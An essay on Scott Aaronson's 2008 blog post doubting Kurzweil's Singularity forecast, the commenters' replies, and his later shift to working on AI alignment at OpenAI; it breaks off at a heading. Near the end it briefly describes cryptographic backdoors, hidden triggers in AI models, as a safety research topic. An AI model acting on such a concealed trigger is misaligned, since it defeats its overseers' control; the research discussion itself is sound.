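# Scott Aaronson's "The Singularity Is Far" (2008), the replies to it, and his later change of view

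## Kurzweil's 2045 forecast and Aaronson's reasons for doubting it

"The Singularity Is Far" is a post about the future of artificial intelligence (AI) by the American computer scientist Scott Aaronson. He published it on his blog, Shtetl-Optimized, on September 7, 2008, according to his *Archive for September, 2008*. Aaronson was a quantum computing theorist who had trained in AI before he changed fields. He wrote the post in response to *The Singularity Is Near*, a 2005 book by the inventor Ray Kurzweil.

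In *The Six Epochs*, the opening chapter of his book, Kurzweil (2005) defined the Singularity as a future period when technology changes so fast that it transforms human life irreversibly. He expected computers to pass the Turing test by the end of the 2020s, conversing so well that a judge could not tell them from people, and the Singularity to follow around 2045. He made these forecasts by extending exponential curves, and claimed that the rate of innovation doubles every decade. Counting each decade of the twenty-first century at its final rate gives 10 × (2 + 4 + … + 1,024), or 20,460 years of progress at the pace of 2000. Kurzweil gave the figure as about 20,000.

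Kurzweil based the 2045 date on projections of computer hardware. AI Impacts' *Kurzweil, The Singularity is Near* (2015), a reconstruction by a group that studies AI forecasts, lays out the steps. In the early 2030s, $1,000 would buy 10¹⁷ computations per second, and the world would spend $10¹² a year on computing. Each year would therefore add at least 10²⁶ computations per second, roughly the capacity of all living human brains. By the mid-2040s, $1,000 would buy 10²⁶ computations per second, and the capacity added each year would be a billion times all human intelligence. In an interview, WNYC Studios' *The future brain*, Kurzweil gave the same multiple as his reason for calling 2045 a singularity. AI Impacts found nothing in the argument to explain why the threshold should be a billionfold when machines would already match humanity in the 2030s. Kurzweil expected the software to come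 from scanning the brain and working out how it operates, and he expected that knowledge to grow exponentially too.

Others used the word "Singularity" differently. Yudkowsky (2007), an essay by the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky, distinguishes three schools. Accelerating Change, Kurzweil's school, holds that technological progress speeds up smoothly enough for people to predict when advances will arrive. The Event Horizon school, which Yudkowsky credited to the novelist and mathematician Vernor Vinge, holds that nobody can predict what smarter-than-human minds will do. Intelligence Explosion, Yudkowsky's own school, holds that such minds will improve their own design, and that each improvement will lead to more. The strong versions of these views conflict. For example, extending Moore's Law (the regular doubling of transistors on a chip) past the arrival of superhuman AI to 2099 contradicts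 both the Event Horizon and Intelligence Explosion schools.

### What Aaronson granted

Aaronson opened with three points of agreement. He thought that suffering may ennoble people but does more harm than good, and said he would press a button to abolish loneliness, disease and death after about five seconds of hesitation. He saw nothing wrong with overcoming nature through technology, and thought the only plausible remedy for the damage technology does is better technology. He also thought that machines that pressed for their rights with originality, humor and wit ought to get them, even if they then made humans obsolete. He added that a singularity is compatible with all known laws of physics.

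Aaronson explained in the comments under *The Singularity Is Far* that by "singularity" he meant an end to mortality and misery through, for example, uploading (running a detailed computer model of a scanned brain). A reader named John Armstrong had complained there that "singularity" was bad mathematics, since exponential growth never reaches infinity. Aaronson replied that a literal singularity might follow if civilization advances in bursts that get exponentially shorter. If the first burst takes 100 years, the next 50 and the next 25, infinitely many fit into 200 years. Kurzweil's own curves don't reach infinity, as he acknowledged, because a rate that doubles every ten years stays finite at every date. Aaronson thought the mistake in Kurzweil's forecast was "extreme technological optimism" rather than bad mathematics.

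Kurzweil knew that exponential curves eventually flatten, but he expected this to happen only at fundamental physical limits, with wars and depressions causing brief interruptions along the way. Aaronson saw "a few fragile and improbable victories" rather than a steady march, and thought human stupidity could undo them, this time on a planetary scale. He admitted that temperament influenced his view as much as Kurzweil's, then gave five reasons that others could argue with.

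### The five reasons

Aaronson gave five reasons for not spending his life worrying about the Singularity. Most of them support only that choice, which is easier to defend than a prediction that the Singularity will come late.

Aaronson's argument from comparative advantage is the clearest example of one that could hold even if human-level AI were ten years away. He thought there was little worth saying about the Singularity in 2008, and that other people were already saying it well. He also thought a few people should devote their lives to the subject, as a few should to asteroid collisions, and that their work reduced the need for others to do so.

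The reason he called most important came from his own field. Theorists of computation can state a problem with perfect clarity, know exactly what would count as a solution, and have no idea how to find one. The standard example is P versus NP, which asks whether a computer can quickly solve every problem whose solutions it can quickly check. Aaronson did not spend his days on it, because far easier questions that probably have to be settled first were still open. He treated "How can we build a human-level AI?" the same way. As advice on choosing research problems this is sound, and researchers in many fields follow it. As evidence about dates it is neutral. Aaronson himself observed that mathematicians had climbed some of the highest peaks, such as Fermat's Last Theorem, though nobody on the way up could say much about the distance to the top. People in that position cannot tell that the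 top is near, and they cannot tell that it is far. One commenter, panefsky, protested that companies still write business plans when they cannot predict the price of oil. Aaronson agreed in reply that AI is so hard that nobody knows how hard it is. (Yudkowsky pressed him on this, and the two disagreed over whether AI has a single "key.")

Another of Aaronson's reasons was that the further off a goal is, the more likely people are to discover on the way why it was the wrong goal. He could not say what discovery might make uploading look like an early-21st-century prejudice, but he thought the lack of a known objection counts for less the longer there is for one to turn up. This argument assumes that the goal is distant, so it cannot also show that, but it does give grounds for not building a career on uploading in particular. Aaronson also asked whether any forecast of the 21st century from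 before 1950 did not now seem mostly quaint. A reader named David offered *Anno Domini 2000*, an 1889 novel by a former prime minister of New Zealand, which has women in high office, universal air travel, air conditioning, and journalists who file copy by "noiseless telegraph." It is a good example, but one success picked out with hindsight does little to weaken the general point.

Aaronson's remaining reasons are the Doomsday Argument, which concerns whether humanity survives and is discussed more fully below, and his experience of AI research, the only one of the two that bears directly on the date. At 12 he tried to write a program that would pass the Turing test, finished the user interface, and got stuck on the part that was supposed to understand the question. At Cornell he programmed soccer-playing robots and learned much more about passing a ball than about intelligence. At Berkeley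 he started out in machine learning. He came away thinking the field was making exciting progress but still had far to go before it repeated the work of a billion years of evolution. He pointed out that a field need not be either failing or about to reach its final goal, and the history of science supports this.

Aaronson wrote that if someone forced him at gunpoint to guess, he would say human-level AI looked like a slog of "many more centuries or millennia." He added in parentheses that black swans, unforeseen events that change the terms of the question, might well turn up before then. This caveat was in his first draft, and he restored it after a reader's comment. In the same discussion he explained that the estimate assumed no black swans, which was "far from a safe assumption." He was therefore guessing how long AI would take if research went on much as before, and he did not say how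 likely that was. He was more guarded about the Singularity, saying only that he was "not at all convinced" it was near, by which he meant "before 2045, or even 2300."

### A slowing century

The post closes with a second argument that the Singularity is far off, based on evidence that others could check. Aaronson granted that the world had changed dramatically in a hundred years. But progress in transportation and energy seemed to him to have slowed, while humanity was exhausting its resources and nearing the number of people the planet can support.

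In comment 61 under the post, Aaronson predicted that by most measures the 21st century would bring much less technological change than the 20th. He argued that the life of an average American changed far more between 1900 and 1950 than between 1950 and 2000. Transportation, construction, power generation and medicine had improved "depressingly little" in half a century, he wrote, and space exploration had retreated after the Moon landings. He put the peak of world oil production at "right about now." He also argued that Moore's Law had essentially ended for the speed of a single processor core, and that further gains would have to come from running many cores in parallel, which helps less on many problems. Many aspects of civilization looked to him like the flattening end of an S-curve, or in the worst case the falling side of a bell curve.

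Michael Vassar, a commenter who had co-written a paper on defenses against self-replicating nanomachines, called this position highly defensible but disputed the details. He argued that life expectancy across the world had risen faster in the recent half-century, that television had taken over four hours of the average person's day, and that the mix of jobs had changed. He thought the pace of change was roughly constant in rich countries and accelerating elsewhere.

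The economist John Quiggin also noticed the slowdown. *Singularity review repost*, which he signed as John Q (2012), republished his 2005 review of Kurzweil's book. He observed that the book had taken six weeks to reach him from America, about as long as a book would have taken in his great-grandfather's day, and that a haircut took as long as it had a century earlier. Unlike Aaronson, he argued that the outcome depends on how demand responds as computing gets cheaper. If a 10 percent fall in price raises the quantity people buy by less than 10 percent, computing shrinks as a share of the economy and general growth fades. If the quantity rises by more than 10 percent, computing's share grows, and a growing part of the economy advances at the pace of the computer industry. Quiggin remained unconvinced that the Singularity was near, but he did not rule out the second case.

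This weakens the slowdown as an argument about AI. Slow cars and old power stations are good evidence against Kurzweil's claim that nearly everything accelerates together, but they are little evidence against an Intelligence Explosion, which needs only one field to advance. Aaronson conceded in the same comment that perhaps none of his evidence mattered, because AI and nanotechnology would make everything else irrelevant.

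### The Doomsday Argument

The Doomsday Argument treats a person's place in the order of human births as evidence about how many births there will be. Suppose only two totals are possible, 200 billion or 200 trillion. Roughly 100 billion births have happened so far, so a person alive today has a birth rank of about 100 billion. Let that person start as an optimist, with 90 percent confidence in the larger total, and regard their own rank as a random draw from all the ranks there will ever be. The chance of drawing this exact rank is 1 in 200 billion on the small total and 1 in 200 trillion on the large one, a ratio of 1,000 to 1. Bayes' theorem multiplies the starting odds by that ratio:

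(1 : 9) × (1,000 : 1) = 1,000 : 9

The probability of the small total rises from 10 percent to about 99.1 percent.

Aaronson gave no such calculation. He imagined civilizations all over the universe that grow exponentially until they use up their planets and die. If a population doubles every generation, the last three generations contain about seven-eighths of everyone who ever lives, so nearly everybody is born close to the end. A person who seems to live just before a catastrophe should therefore not be surprised. Aaronson knew the rebuttals and the replies to them, and claimed only that the argument left "a certain check on futurian optimism."

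Even that conclusion depends on the assumption of a random draw. A commenter called Moodworves objected that one can't conclude anything without knowing what share of pre-singularity people live in worlds that go on to have a singularity. If nine worlds with a long future and one with a short future each have the same 100 billion early people, then nine in ten early people live in worlds with a long future. Learning that one is early then changes nothing, and the optimist's estimate of the chance of a long future stays at 90 percent. Philosophers still dispute which way of counting is right.

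Vassar's objection concerned the reference class, the group from which the Doomsday Argument treats each person as a random draw. He noted that the argument does not make anyone wonder why they are not a bacterium, so the class must exclude some minds or organisms. If technology changes people enough, the class may exclude their descendants too. A singularity, like an extinction, would then keep the total number of births "like ours" small, and the argument could no longer be used to tell the two apart. Vassar added that a war that threw civilization back to the Middle Ages would leave room for long ages of further human births, an outcome that is unlikely under the argument. Technologies powerful enough to end humanity or remake it fit the argument better.

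Aaronson replied that he found it hard to put post-singularity minds in a different reference class, because of the Church-Turing thesis, so the question "why am I not one of them?" still applied. Vassar answered that this criterion seemed to exclude many living humans while including a brain the size of Jupiter. He added that the future might hold only a few enormous minds, which would barely change the total. Adding a million such minds to 200 billion births, for example, would increase it by one part in 200,000. Aaronson answered the first point with a joke about feeling his own brain swell to the size of Jupiter when he learned a theorem in probability. He did not answer the second, which seems the stronger of the two because it holds even if he was right about the reference class.

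### Faster, or beyond understanding

The post's most technical argument also relies on the Church-Turing thesis and concerns what superhuman minds would be like, regardless of when they arrive. In a passage that Kurzweil reprinted, Vinge expected a future as different from the human past as humans are from the lower animals. Aaronson did not accept this comparison, though he agreed with much of the rest of the forecast.

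His case rests on two kinds of abstract machine. A finite automaton reads a string one symbol at a time, and its only memory is a fixed number of internal states. No finite automaton can tell, for strings of every length, whether a row of *a*'s is followed by the same number of *b*'s. If one has ten states, at least two different numbers of *a*'s from zero to ten must leave it in the same state. It will then give both strings the same answer when the same number of *b*'s follows, even when that is the right number for only one of them. A Turing machine also has an unlimited tape that it can write to and read from, which makes the task easy.

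According to the Church-Turing thesis, a Turing machine can carry out every effective computation, so no third kind of machine is as far above it as it is above the automaton. A single universal machine can also imitate any other machine step by step, given a description of it. Past a certain threshold, computers differ in speed and memory but not in what they can compute in principle. Aaronson suggested that the same might be true of minds. A mind that ran 10,000 times faster than a human one would fit 10,000 days of thought, about 27 years, into a single day, and would live the equivalent of an 80-year human life in about three days. Aaronson granted that this would be impressive, but he thought people could still follow such a mind's history by playing it in "extreme slow motion." Robin Hanson, an economist who wrote with Yudkowsky on the blog Overcoming Bias, accepted many of the post's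 points in his reply, *Aaronson on Singularity* (2008), including that AIs would be comprehensible.

In his 2006 article *Reinventing humanity*, Kurzweil put the human brain at 10¹⁶ calculations per second. Someone doing those calculations by hand, one per second, would need over 300 million years to reproduce one second of one brain's activity. The thesis guarantees that this imitation is possible, given enough paper, but the person doing it might not understand any of it.

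Anna Salamon, who had come to the post from Overcoming Bias, raised a different objection in comment 80. She asked in what sense humans are universal computers. The best interpretation she could find was that people can imitate a Turing machine if they have training, pen and paper, but one could probably do the same with mice. Her example was rule 110, which updates a row of black and white cells by setting each cell's next color according to its present color and those of its two neighbors. The mice would have only eight patterns to learn, yet rule 110 can carry out any computation, given a long enough row and the right starting colors. If conditioned mice and a device to record the cells would make a universal computer, universality cannot put humans in the same class as Jupiter-sized brains while excluding mice. She proposed other measures of intelligence, including speed combined with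 how easily one can reprogram the system.

Aaronson answered that the analogy between intelligence and computing power was "not all that strong," though perhaps stronger than Salamon allowed. He was unsure that rats could compute universally in any nontrivial sense, or could even learn XOR, the function that is true when exactly one of two inputs is true. That doubt is relevant because rule 110 computes the XOR of the other two cells whenever the left-hand neighbor is black. He added that humans differ from other animals in that one can "feed in an arbitrary program," and that for a task as absurd as spending a lifetime hunched over a monitor, the best animal to train is probably a human. This reply keeps a difference between people and mice, but no longer a mathematical one. Reprogrammability was on Salamon's own list, it comes in degrees, and no theorem sets its upper limit at the human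 level.

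## The replies from Overcoming Bias readers and Kurzweil's defenders

Readers left 113 comments under *The Singularity Is Far*, and Hanson replied on Overcoming Bias. Most of Aaronson's critics from that blog expected superhuman AI much sooner than he did, but few of them defended Kurzweil. Yudkowsky complained that Kurzweil saw every technology as "an amazing neat product you purchase at a store." Another reader recalled in *Review of Kurzweil, 'The Singularity is Near'* that Kurzweil's writings and public persona had long been a reason not to take the subject seriously, until Overcoming Bias presented it more sensibly.

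Some replies disputed Aaronson's guess that human-level AI was centuries or millennia away. Others disputed the step from "far" to "not worth working on," which could be wrong even if the guess was right.

### Does a hard problem have to be a distant one?

Yudkowsky agreed with Aaronson, against Kurzweil, that AI depends on research breakthroughs, so Moore's Law can't be used to predict when it will arrive. But he thought the same ignorance meant that nobody could say AI was far off. Astronomers know what it takes to make a star from hydrogen, so they can rule out a clever shortcut, but nobody understood intelligence well enough to rule one out for AI. A problem feels very hard to anyone who doesn't know how to solve it, and Yudkowsky thought Aaronson had mistaken that feeling for knowledge about the date. His examples were flight and atomic energy, which looked fifty years off or impossible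 both a century before they were achieved and five years before.

Aaronson replied that he claimed little positive knowledge and was only making the kind of probabilistic guess that a Bayesian can't avoid. He also disputed one of the examples, writing that physicists in the 1930s quickly saw that a nuclear bomb was possible, but only "by converting a whole country into a uranium-enrichment factory," as the physicist Niels Bohr had put it. They could not foresee, he said, that the United States would enter the war and do so. Vassar, citing a biography of the physicist Leo Szilard, answered that most physicists still thought nuclear chain reactions impossible in 1939, and that Albert Einstein and Enrico Fermi were especially resistant.

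In a nuclear chain reaction, each nucleus that splits releases neutrons that split others. Up to the end of 1938, the history supports Yudkowsky. Ernest Rutherford, who discovered the atomic nucleus, called the controlled production of nuclear energy "moonshine," though he stressed that he meant with the means and knowledge of the day. According to Invention & Technology's *The Atom Bomb Part 1*, Bohr and Einstein were among those who agreed. Even Szilard, the idea's most determined advocate, gave up. He had pursued it since 1933 and had applied for a patent, but in his reminiscences in *The Intellectual Migration* he described writing to the British Admiralty to withdraw the application because he could not make the process work. The letter is dated December 21, 1938. That same month, chemists in Germany found that neutrons split uranium. Szilard heard the news in January and cancelled his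 letter. Fermi's team started the first reactor in December 1942, less than four years after Szilard had written it.

Opinion moved fast after the discovery of fission, which supports Aaronson. Fermi's first response to Szilard's fears was "Nuts!", by which he meant a probability of about 10 percent. On March 3, 1939, Szilard and a colleague took one afternoon to detect the neutrons that a chain reaction requires, and Fermi soon confirmed the result with his own experiment. Vassar was wrong about Einstein, at least for 1939. Szilard recalled that Einstein first heard from him that summer that a chain reaction was possible, and saw the implications very quickly.

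Physicists took longer to accept that a bomb was feasible. According to Weart's *Scientists with a secret* (1976), Fermi, Bohr and the leading French team all thought it unlikely for many years, if ever. They were right about the bomb they had in mind, which would have needed tons of natural uranium. In *A negative influence by Bohr and working in secret*, Teller recalled that Bohr made the remark about turning the country into a factory to explain why nobody could build a bomb, so it is poor evidence that physicists knew one was feasible. Bohr was right that the obstacle was separating out the rare isotope uranium-235, but he overestimated the difficulty. In spring 1940 two physicists in Britain, Otto Frisch and Rudolf Peierls, worked out that enough of the isotope could be isolated.

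Aaronson said he did not know what scientists had thought about flight around 1898. In 1901, two years before he and his brother Orville made their first powered flight, Wilbur Wright predicted that people would fly one day, but not in his lifetime, according to the U.S. Centennial of Flight Commission. Orville remembered the phrase as "not within a thousand years."

Yudkowsky's examples are hand-picked successes, and plenty of goals that looked distant really were distant. But the examples are good evidence that near and distant inventions can look alike to the people working on them, which is all he needed to show. They undermine Aaronson's guess without establishing an earlier date.

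Aaronson suspected that most of the disagreement lay in Yudkowsky's phrase "AI's key." He saw AI as a problem like cancer or climate change, with "a million little keys" that open doors to more keys. He allowed that someone might find a single key the next year, but said that a message from extraterrestrials might also arrive by then, or a disease might end civilization. He had no idea how to assign probabilities to such events.

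The atomic bomb also depended on more than one discovery. Weart lists nine, and physicists made eight of them between December 1938 and the spring of 1940. A problem that requires many discoveries can be solved quickly when each one shows people where to look next. Aaronson's argument works only if AI requires many discoveries and they come slowly, and he gave no evidence about their pace.

### Newman's ten-year lag

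William Newman, another commenter, agreed that AI would take several elegant insights and a lot of tedious work, but still expected it soon. Judging by the number of genes that control the brain's layout, he thought a machine that learns about as well as a baby's brain need be no more complicated to design than the Unix operating system or the Arpanet, the forerunner of the internet. He said that in such cases a working system had appeared about a decade after the hardware became affordable. He knew of exceptions, including an analysis of the stability of orbits that took mathematicians centuries, but thought them uncommon since the Industrial Revolution. He also argued that if a lack of ideas were holding AI back, a modern program for recognizing faces or playing backgammon should often run well on computers more than ten years old, and he thought this seldom happened.

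Newman took his hardware date from the roboticist Hans Moravec, whose estimates of the brain's computing power implied that "somewhat-economical" machines would arrive within a decade, by about 2018. Adding ten years for the design gives human-level AI by about 2028, slightly ahead of Kurzweil's forecast for the Turing test.

The forecast date depends on the hardware estimate, but less than one might expect. A commenter on Hanson's later post *When Is “Soon”?* objected that neither Moravec nor Kurzweil was a neuroscientist, and cited an estimate of 10¹⁸ operations per second from the Blue Brain Project, a brain simulation effort. This is a hundred times Kurzweil's figure of 10¹⁶. If Newman's estimate was also too low by a factor of 100, and computing power per dollar doubles every 18 months, the hardware would arrive 6.6 doublings, or about ten years, late, which moves the forecast to 2038.

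The argument from genes is weaker, because a short design can take a very long time to find. The human genome has about three billion base pairs, each worth two bits, so it would fit in roughly 750 megabytes, and the part that lays out the brain must be smaller. But a ten-digit combination is also short, and a thief may need ten billion tries to guess it. Aaronson did not answer Newman in the thread. He came closest in a comment about nanotechnology, where he described AI researchers as "playing catch-up against three billion years of evolution." That explains why a compact design might be hard to discover, but it doesn't establish a rate of discovery either, since engineers may search far faster than natural selection did.

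Newman and Yudkowsky both thought Aaronson's estimate was unfounded, but their reasons were incompatible. Newman used hardware trends to estimate when AI would arrive, while Yudkowsky thought those trends were useless for predicting it.

### The missing caveat

Vassar thought that the forecast of a long slog came close to contradicting Aaronson's own argument that distant goals usually turn out to be the wrong ones. He could think of only a few goals that people had reached through centuries of steady progress, and essentially none that had taken millennia. He granted that AI might be one of the few. One could say that Blaise Pascal, who built a calculating machine in the 17th century, founded the field, and that it was still "not obviously closer to the end than to the beginning."

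Vassar's comment led Aaronson to restore his caveat about black swans, which he had cut for fear of confusing people. Restoring it conceded a good deal to Vassar, whose point was that long, uninterrupted slogs are rare. The caveat also made the estimate harder to refute, since Aaronson could count any early success as a black swan.

Hanson posted his reply before Aaronson qualified his estimate, so the excerpt in *Aaronson on Singularity* ends the sentence at "millennia," and Hanson's readers judged the estimate without the qualification. One complained that it had "no justification whatsoever." Another called the argument "suspiciously kitchen sink," a pile of unconnected reasons for a conclusion that Aaronson wanted for emotional reasons. The first complaint is fair, because Aaronson's experience of AI research was weak evidence for such a long-range forecast. The second is less fair, because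 people can have several unconnected reasons for choosing what to work on.

### Preparing for an unknown date

A commenter called Jay argued that humanity would have only one chance to get the Singularity right, so it was safer to assume it was close. He then wondered whether anyone could prepare for it at all. Aaronson replied that this was exactly the question, and asked how people could know what to do if the Singularity was many centuries off, or whether their preparations would do more harm than good.

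Vladimir Nesov, another commenter, pointed out that nobody could be sure powerful AI was centuries off. He argued that most mistakes in mathematics can be corrected later, but the first powerful AI might settle the future irreversibly. Given the uncertainty and the stakes, he thought a plan was needed whether or not one believed AI was near. Aaronson said he understood this, but doubted how much thinking about it "at such an early stage" would help. Nesov answered that nobody knew it was an early stage, and that there was not yet a research community that understood the problem. Aaronson did not reply to that comment.

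Fermi and Szilard had disagreed in much the same way in 1939. Szilard recalled that both wanted to be conservative, but Fermi thought this meant playing down the chance of a chain reaction, while Szilard thought it meant assuming the worst and taking precautions. When Fermi called 10 percent a remote possibility, their colleague Isidor Rabi objected that it isn't remote if "we may die of it."

Szilard's own efforts give mixed support to the case for early preparation. By 1935 he was urging physicists to share dangerous results only with laboratories in a few countries. Leading British physicists thought his chain reaction unworkable, and they were right about the mechanisms he was then considering. He still had a plan ready when fission was announced four years later. The plan failed at first because a French team published its results, and physicists' censorship of their own work became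 fairly complete only more than a year later. Szilard also drafted the letter, signed by Einstein, that led President Roosevelt to appoint a committee on uranium. Although he had feared the bomb from the start, he thus helped launch the American project, the kind of outcome Aaronson worried about.

The philosopher Toby Ord later made both sides of this dispute more precise in an essay for Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute. People see distant threats poorly, so they may work on the wrong risk or put great effort into something that later tools would make easy. He thought it plausible that specific research done early has less than a tenth of the value of the same research done later, which favors Aaronson. But early work that sets a better direction or brings in more people could plausibly be worth ten times as much as it would be later. Ord also credited Owen Cotton-Barratt with another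 reason for doing some research early. If the danger comes sooner than expected, few people will have worked on it, so each person's contribution will count for more.

On this account, Aaronson had a reasonable case in 2008 against doing detailed technical work. He had no such case against Nesov's complaint that a research community was missing, because building one is the kind of work that gains most from an early start. Ord still recommends planning for many possible dates. In Forethought's *Broad Timelines* (2026), he argues that nobody has enough evidence to say precisely when AI will transform the world. His 80 percent range is 3 to 100 years, according to *Monday AI Radar 18*.

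### Hanson's other route

Hanson conceded most of the points that Yudkowsky and Newman had disputed. He agreed that hand-coded AI seemed "damn hard and far off," that most economists saw steady, modest growth, and that Aaronson should not be building AIs. His concern was whole brain emulation, or uploading, which he thought likely "within a half century or so," or by about 2058.

Brain emulation avoids the objection Aaronson called most important. People could copy a brain without understanding why the copy thinks, whereas programming intelligence directly may require them to answer many questions about how it works. But scanning a brain in enough detail and modeling its cells may also be very hard, and no one has yet emulated a human brain. Hanson's short post gave no calculation to support its estimate of half a century.

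Aaronson did not respond to Hanson under his own post, but he discussed brain scanning with Vassar. Vassar expected molecular nanotechnology, the building of machines atom by atom, to make brain simulation possible within decades. Aaronson cited the physicist Richard Jones, who argued that designing tiny machines to work in the hot, wet environment of the body would mean reinventing molecular biology. A commenter called KaoriBlue described a method that avoids this difficulty by freezing a brain, slicing it and imaging the slices. KaoriBlue thought researchers were close to reconstructing the rough circuitry of the visual cortex this way, but that understanding it would be much harder.

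Hanson's main complaint was that people neglected emulation, and it would stand even if his date were wrong by decades. He wanted people who planned for poverty, ecology or population to take emulation into account, though he did not want many more people working to bring it about. He thought it deserved more attention than the depletion of the Medicare trust fund or even global warming. He argued that studying the subject could reduce the ignorance Aaronson described, but that almost no good academics studied it, mainly because they found it silly. He asked Aaronson to help change that.

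Hanson argued in *When Is "Soon"?* that calling an event "soon" is informative only in comparison with some other timescale. Fifty years is a long time in a research career but well within the horizon of climate policy. Vassar made the same point to Aaronson, observing that people thought it conservative to expect as much technological change in the 21st century as in the 20th, and equally conservative to plan for global warming and Medicare as if nothing would change. Aaronson agreed that the two attitudes contradict each other. He avoided the contradiction by predicting slower technological change in the 21st century than in the 20th, so his reply depended on that prediction.

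### Kurzweil's supporters and critics

Americo, one of the few commenters who defended Kurzweil's central claim, argued that change accelerates because each useful invention frees resources and creates the conditions for the next, as writing did for the combustion engine. He said that for most of history people lived as their parents had, but that great changes then came once in a generation, later twice, and now come twice in a decade. He was more worried than Kurzweil about surviving them. The mechanism is plausible, but it does not determine a rate, and the count depends on what one calls a great change. Vassar, who was not a sceptic about the Singularity, argued that progress might instead slow sharply within 30 or 40 years. Investment in science had grown exponentially while progress stayed roughly constant, and the world would by then run out of new populations to bring into research.

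Another commenter, Cesium, disputed Aaronson's view of progress as a few fragile and improbable victories, noting that people had kept fire for 100,000 years and livestock for 10,000, and had domesticated several species. John Sidles replied with a joke in which a Neanderthal commission on the risk of extinction expressed the same optimism. He had found the gap in Cesium's argument, since technologies can survive the people who invented them.

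Brian Wang pointed to work already under way and argued that people could reach many of the Singularity's goals without AI or advanced nanotechnology. He thought the right choices could raise world economic growth to 10 or 15 percent a year. At 10 percent, the economy would double about every seven years. Growth has since stayed far below that, and several of the fixes he called easy, such as cement that absorbs carbon dioxide, have not solved the problems he expected them to solve. He was more persuasive about why some fields had stalled. He wrote that molecular nanotechnology had received almost no money, and that a person who stays on the couch gets no closer to finishing a marathon. Slow progress in a neglected field is weak evidence that its goal would take many years of serious work to reach.

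Some sceptics had weaker arguments than Aaronson's. Kurzweil (2006), in *Response to 'The Singularity Is Always Near'*, had already answered the complaint that exponential curves never reach infinity. He compared the Singularity to a black hole's event horizon, which is difficult to see past, rather than to a point of infinite density. James Croft argued that computers only follow their programs, so a machine programmed for a million cases will fail on the next one. That is a problem for hand-written rules, but not in the same way for a program that learns from data. Another commenter, Cody, had already mentioned such a program, which rediscovered Kepler's third law of planetary motion.

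Bram Cohen, a programmer, said people were predicting the Singularity sooner than he expected high-definition videoconferencing to be everywhere. It was a good joke about overoptimistic forecasts, though video calls became routine for office workers in 2020.

A commenter on Overcoming Bias distrusted Kurzweil after being his customer. Almost twenty years earlier, the commenter had persuaded their firm to buy Kurzweil's text-recognition software to scan and search large volumes of paper for two big clients. The purchase went badly, and the commenter estimated that Kurzweil's predictions of when scanning would become more practical than retyping were off by a factor of about four. The commenter expected to be long dead before his Singularity arrived. In 2008, Kurzweil's Singularity was 37 years away. One product is a small sample, but multiplying 37 years by four gives 148 years, which moves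 the date to 2156. Aaronson would still have called that "near," since his cutoff was 2300.

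## From the 2009 debate with Yudkowsky to the 2023 admission of error

In 2009 Aaronson and Yudkowsky recorded a video debate for Bloggingheads.tv, mostly about the Singularity and the interpretation of quantum mechanics. Aaronson recalls in *On being wrong about AI* (2023) that he said he knew of no principle that ruled out superhuman AI but was radically uncertain how long it would take. His "uncertainty was in the exponent," and for all he knew it might take thousands of years. He recalls that Yudkowsky was incredulous and that he responded by reasserting his view more strongly.

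The argument continued on Aaronson's blog, under his post announcing the recording, *My diavlog with Eliezer Yudkowsky*. A reader called null objected to a wait of more than 1,000 years and asked what human intelligence can do that computers can't do yet and are unlikely to do in the next 20 years. Aaronson's whole answer was "Write your comment." This was a joke, but it also implied that computers were unlikely to be able to write such a comment by 2029. ChatGPT could do so by the end of 2022.

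Another reader thought it silly to spend time on the Singularity. Aaronson disagreed, arguing that anyone who believed it was near, and that people's actions now had "even a fighting chance" of affecting it in predictable ways, ought to be as obsessed with it as Yudkowsky was. His own calm therefore depended heavily on when he expected the Singularity to arrive.

### The years before the pandemic

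Aaronson still held his view in May 2012, when a reader asked him whether intelligent robots without empathy would turn into psychopaths. He repeated that AI had no single "key" and said he certainly didn't expect anyone to find one soon. A commenter asked how quickly an AI might take over the world and whether to give money to Yudkowsky's institute. Aaronson answered that he "fully" stood by his 2008 post on such questions. He advised donating only to support what the institute already did, such as its conferences and Yudkowsky's blog posts, because nobody could tell whether research on friendly AI would make a catastrophe more or less likely.

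Aaronson saw no mathematical barrier to an AI that improves itself, since simple programs can already rewrite their own code and generate programs more complicated than themselves. He still thought people could follow any AI's thinking if it were slowed down enough, but now allowed that it might have to be slowed by a factor of 10²⁰. At that rate, following one second of the machine's thought would take about three trillion years, over 200 times the age of the universe.

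Aaronson also wrote in 2012 that the founders of AI had looked for a key and had disdained statistical methods, which need huge amounts of processing power and enormous collections of text such as the web. The evidence that the key-seekers were "on the wrong side of history" seemed to him to get stronger every year. He was right about this. But computing power and the web were both growing fast, which gave anyone who thought AI depended on them a reason to expect it sooner than "centuries or millennia," and Aaronson did not revise his estimate.

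In 2013 volunteers transcribed the debate, and Yudkowsky's institute, MIRI, announced the transcript in *New Transcript* (2013). That year MIRI's director, Luke Muehlhauser, asked Aaronson whether his views depended on AI being several centuries away. Aaronson said that if he gave significant weight to AI arriving within a few decades, he would almost certainly think differently about which tasks were most pressing.

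A year later, a chatbot called Eugene Goostman was in the news for supposedly passing the Turing test. Aaronson thought that one could build a vastly better chatbot by training it on all the text on the internet, which was close to the idea that eventually worked. He wondered why the experts weren't trying this, and assumed they had a good reason.

The idea rested on an argument Aaronson had known since about 2000. A program that predicts text well can also compress it, by giving shorter codes to more probable words. A word with a predicted probability of 1/2 takes one bit, and a word with a probability of 1/1,024 takes ten. To compress all of Wikipedia as far as possible, a program might have to capture much of human intelligence and of the world that Wikipedia describes. Aaronson later found that Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI, thought about the company's work in the same way.

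### From GPT-3 to OpenAI

Aaronson changed his mind "sometime during the pandemic." In 2020, OpenAI released GPT-3, a large language model, which is a neural network that learns from vast amounts of text to predict what comes next. Most of the improvement came from scaling (more computing power, more data and a larger model) rather than from a new kind of network. Readers told Aaronson that GPT-3 was a mere "stochastic parrot," no different from ELIZA, a chatbot of the 1960s, but he thought the evidence showed that a revolution was imminent.

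Aaronson took leave from the University of Texas at Austin and was a visiting researcher on OpenAI's alignment team from 2022 to 2024, according to the newsletter OSV. Alignment is the effort to make AI systems pursue what people want. He told The Texas Orator (2024) that his subject was the theoretical foundations of AI safety. In *Why am I not terrified of AI?* (March 2023), he gave watermarking and cryptographic backdoors as examples. Watermarking uses a secret key to bias a model's choice of words so that anyone with the key can later recognize the text as machine-made. Cryptographic backdoors are hidden triggers that only someone with a secret key can activate.

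In 2008 Aaronson had doubted that thinking about AI's dangers would help "at such an early stage." Once he thought that stage had passed, he spent two years working on those dangers, as his answer to Muehlhauser had implied he would.

### Six points in his defense

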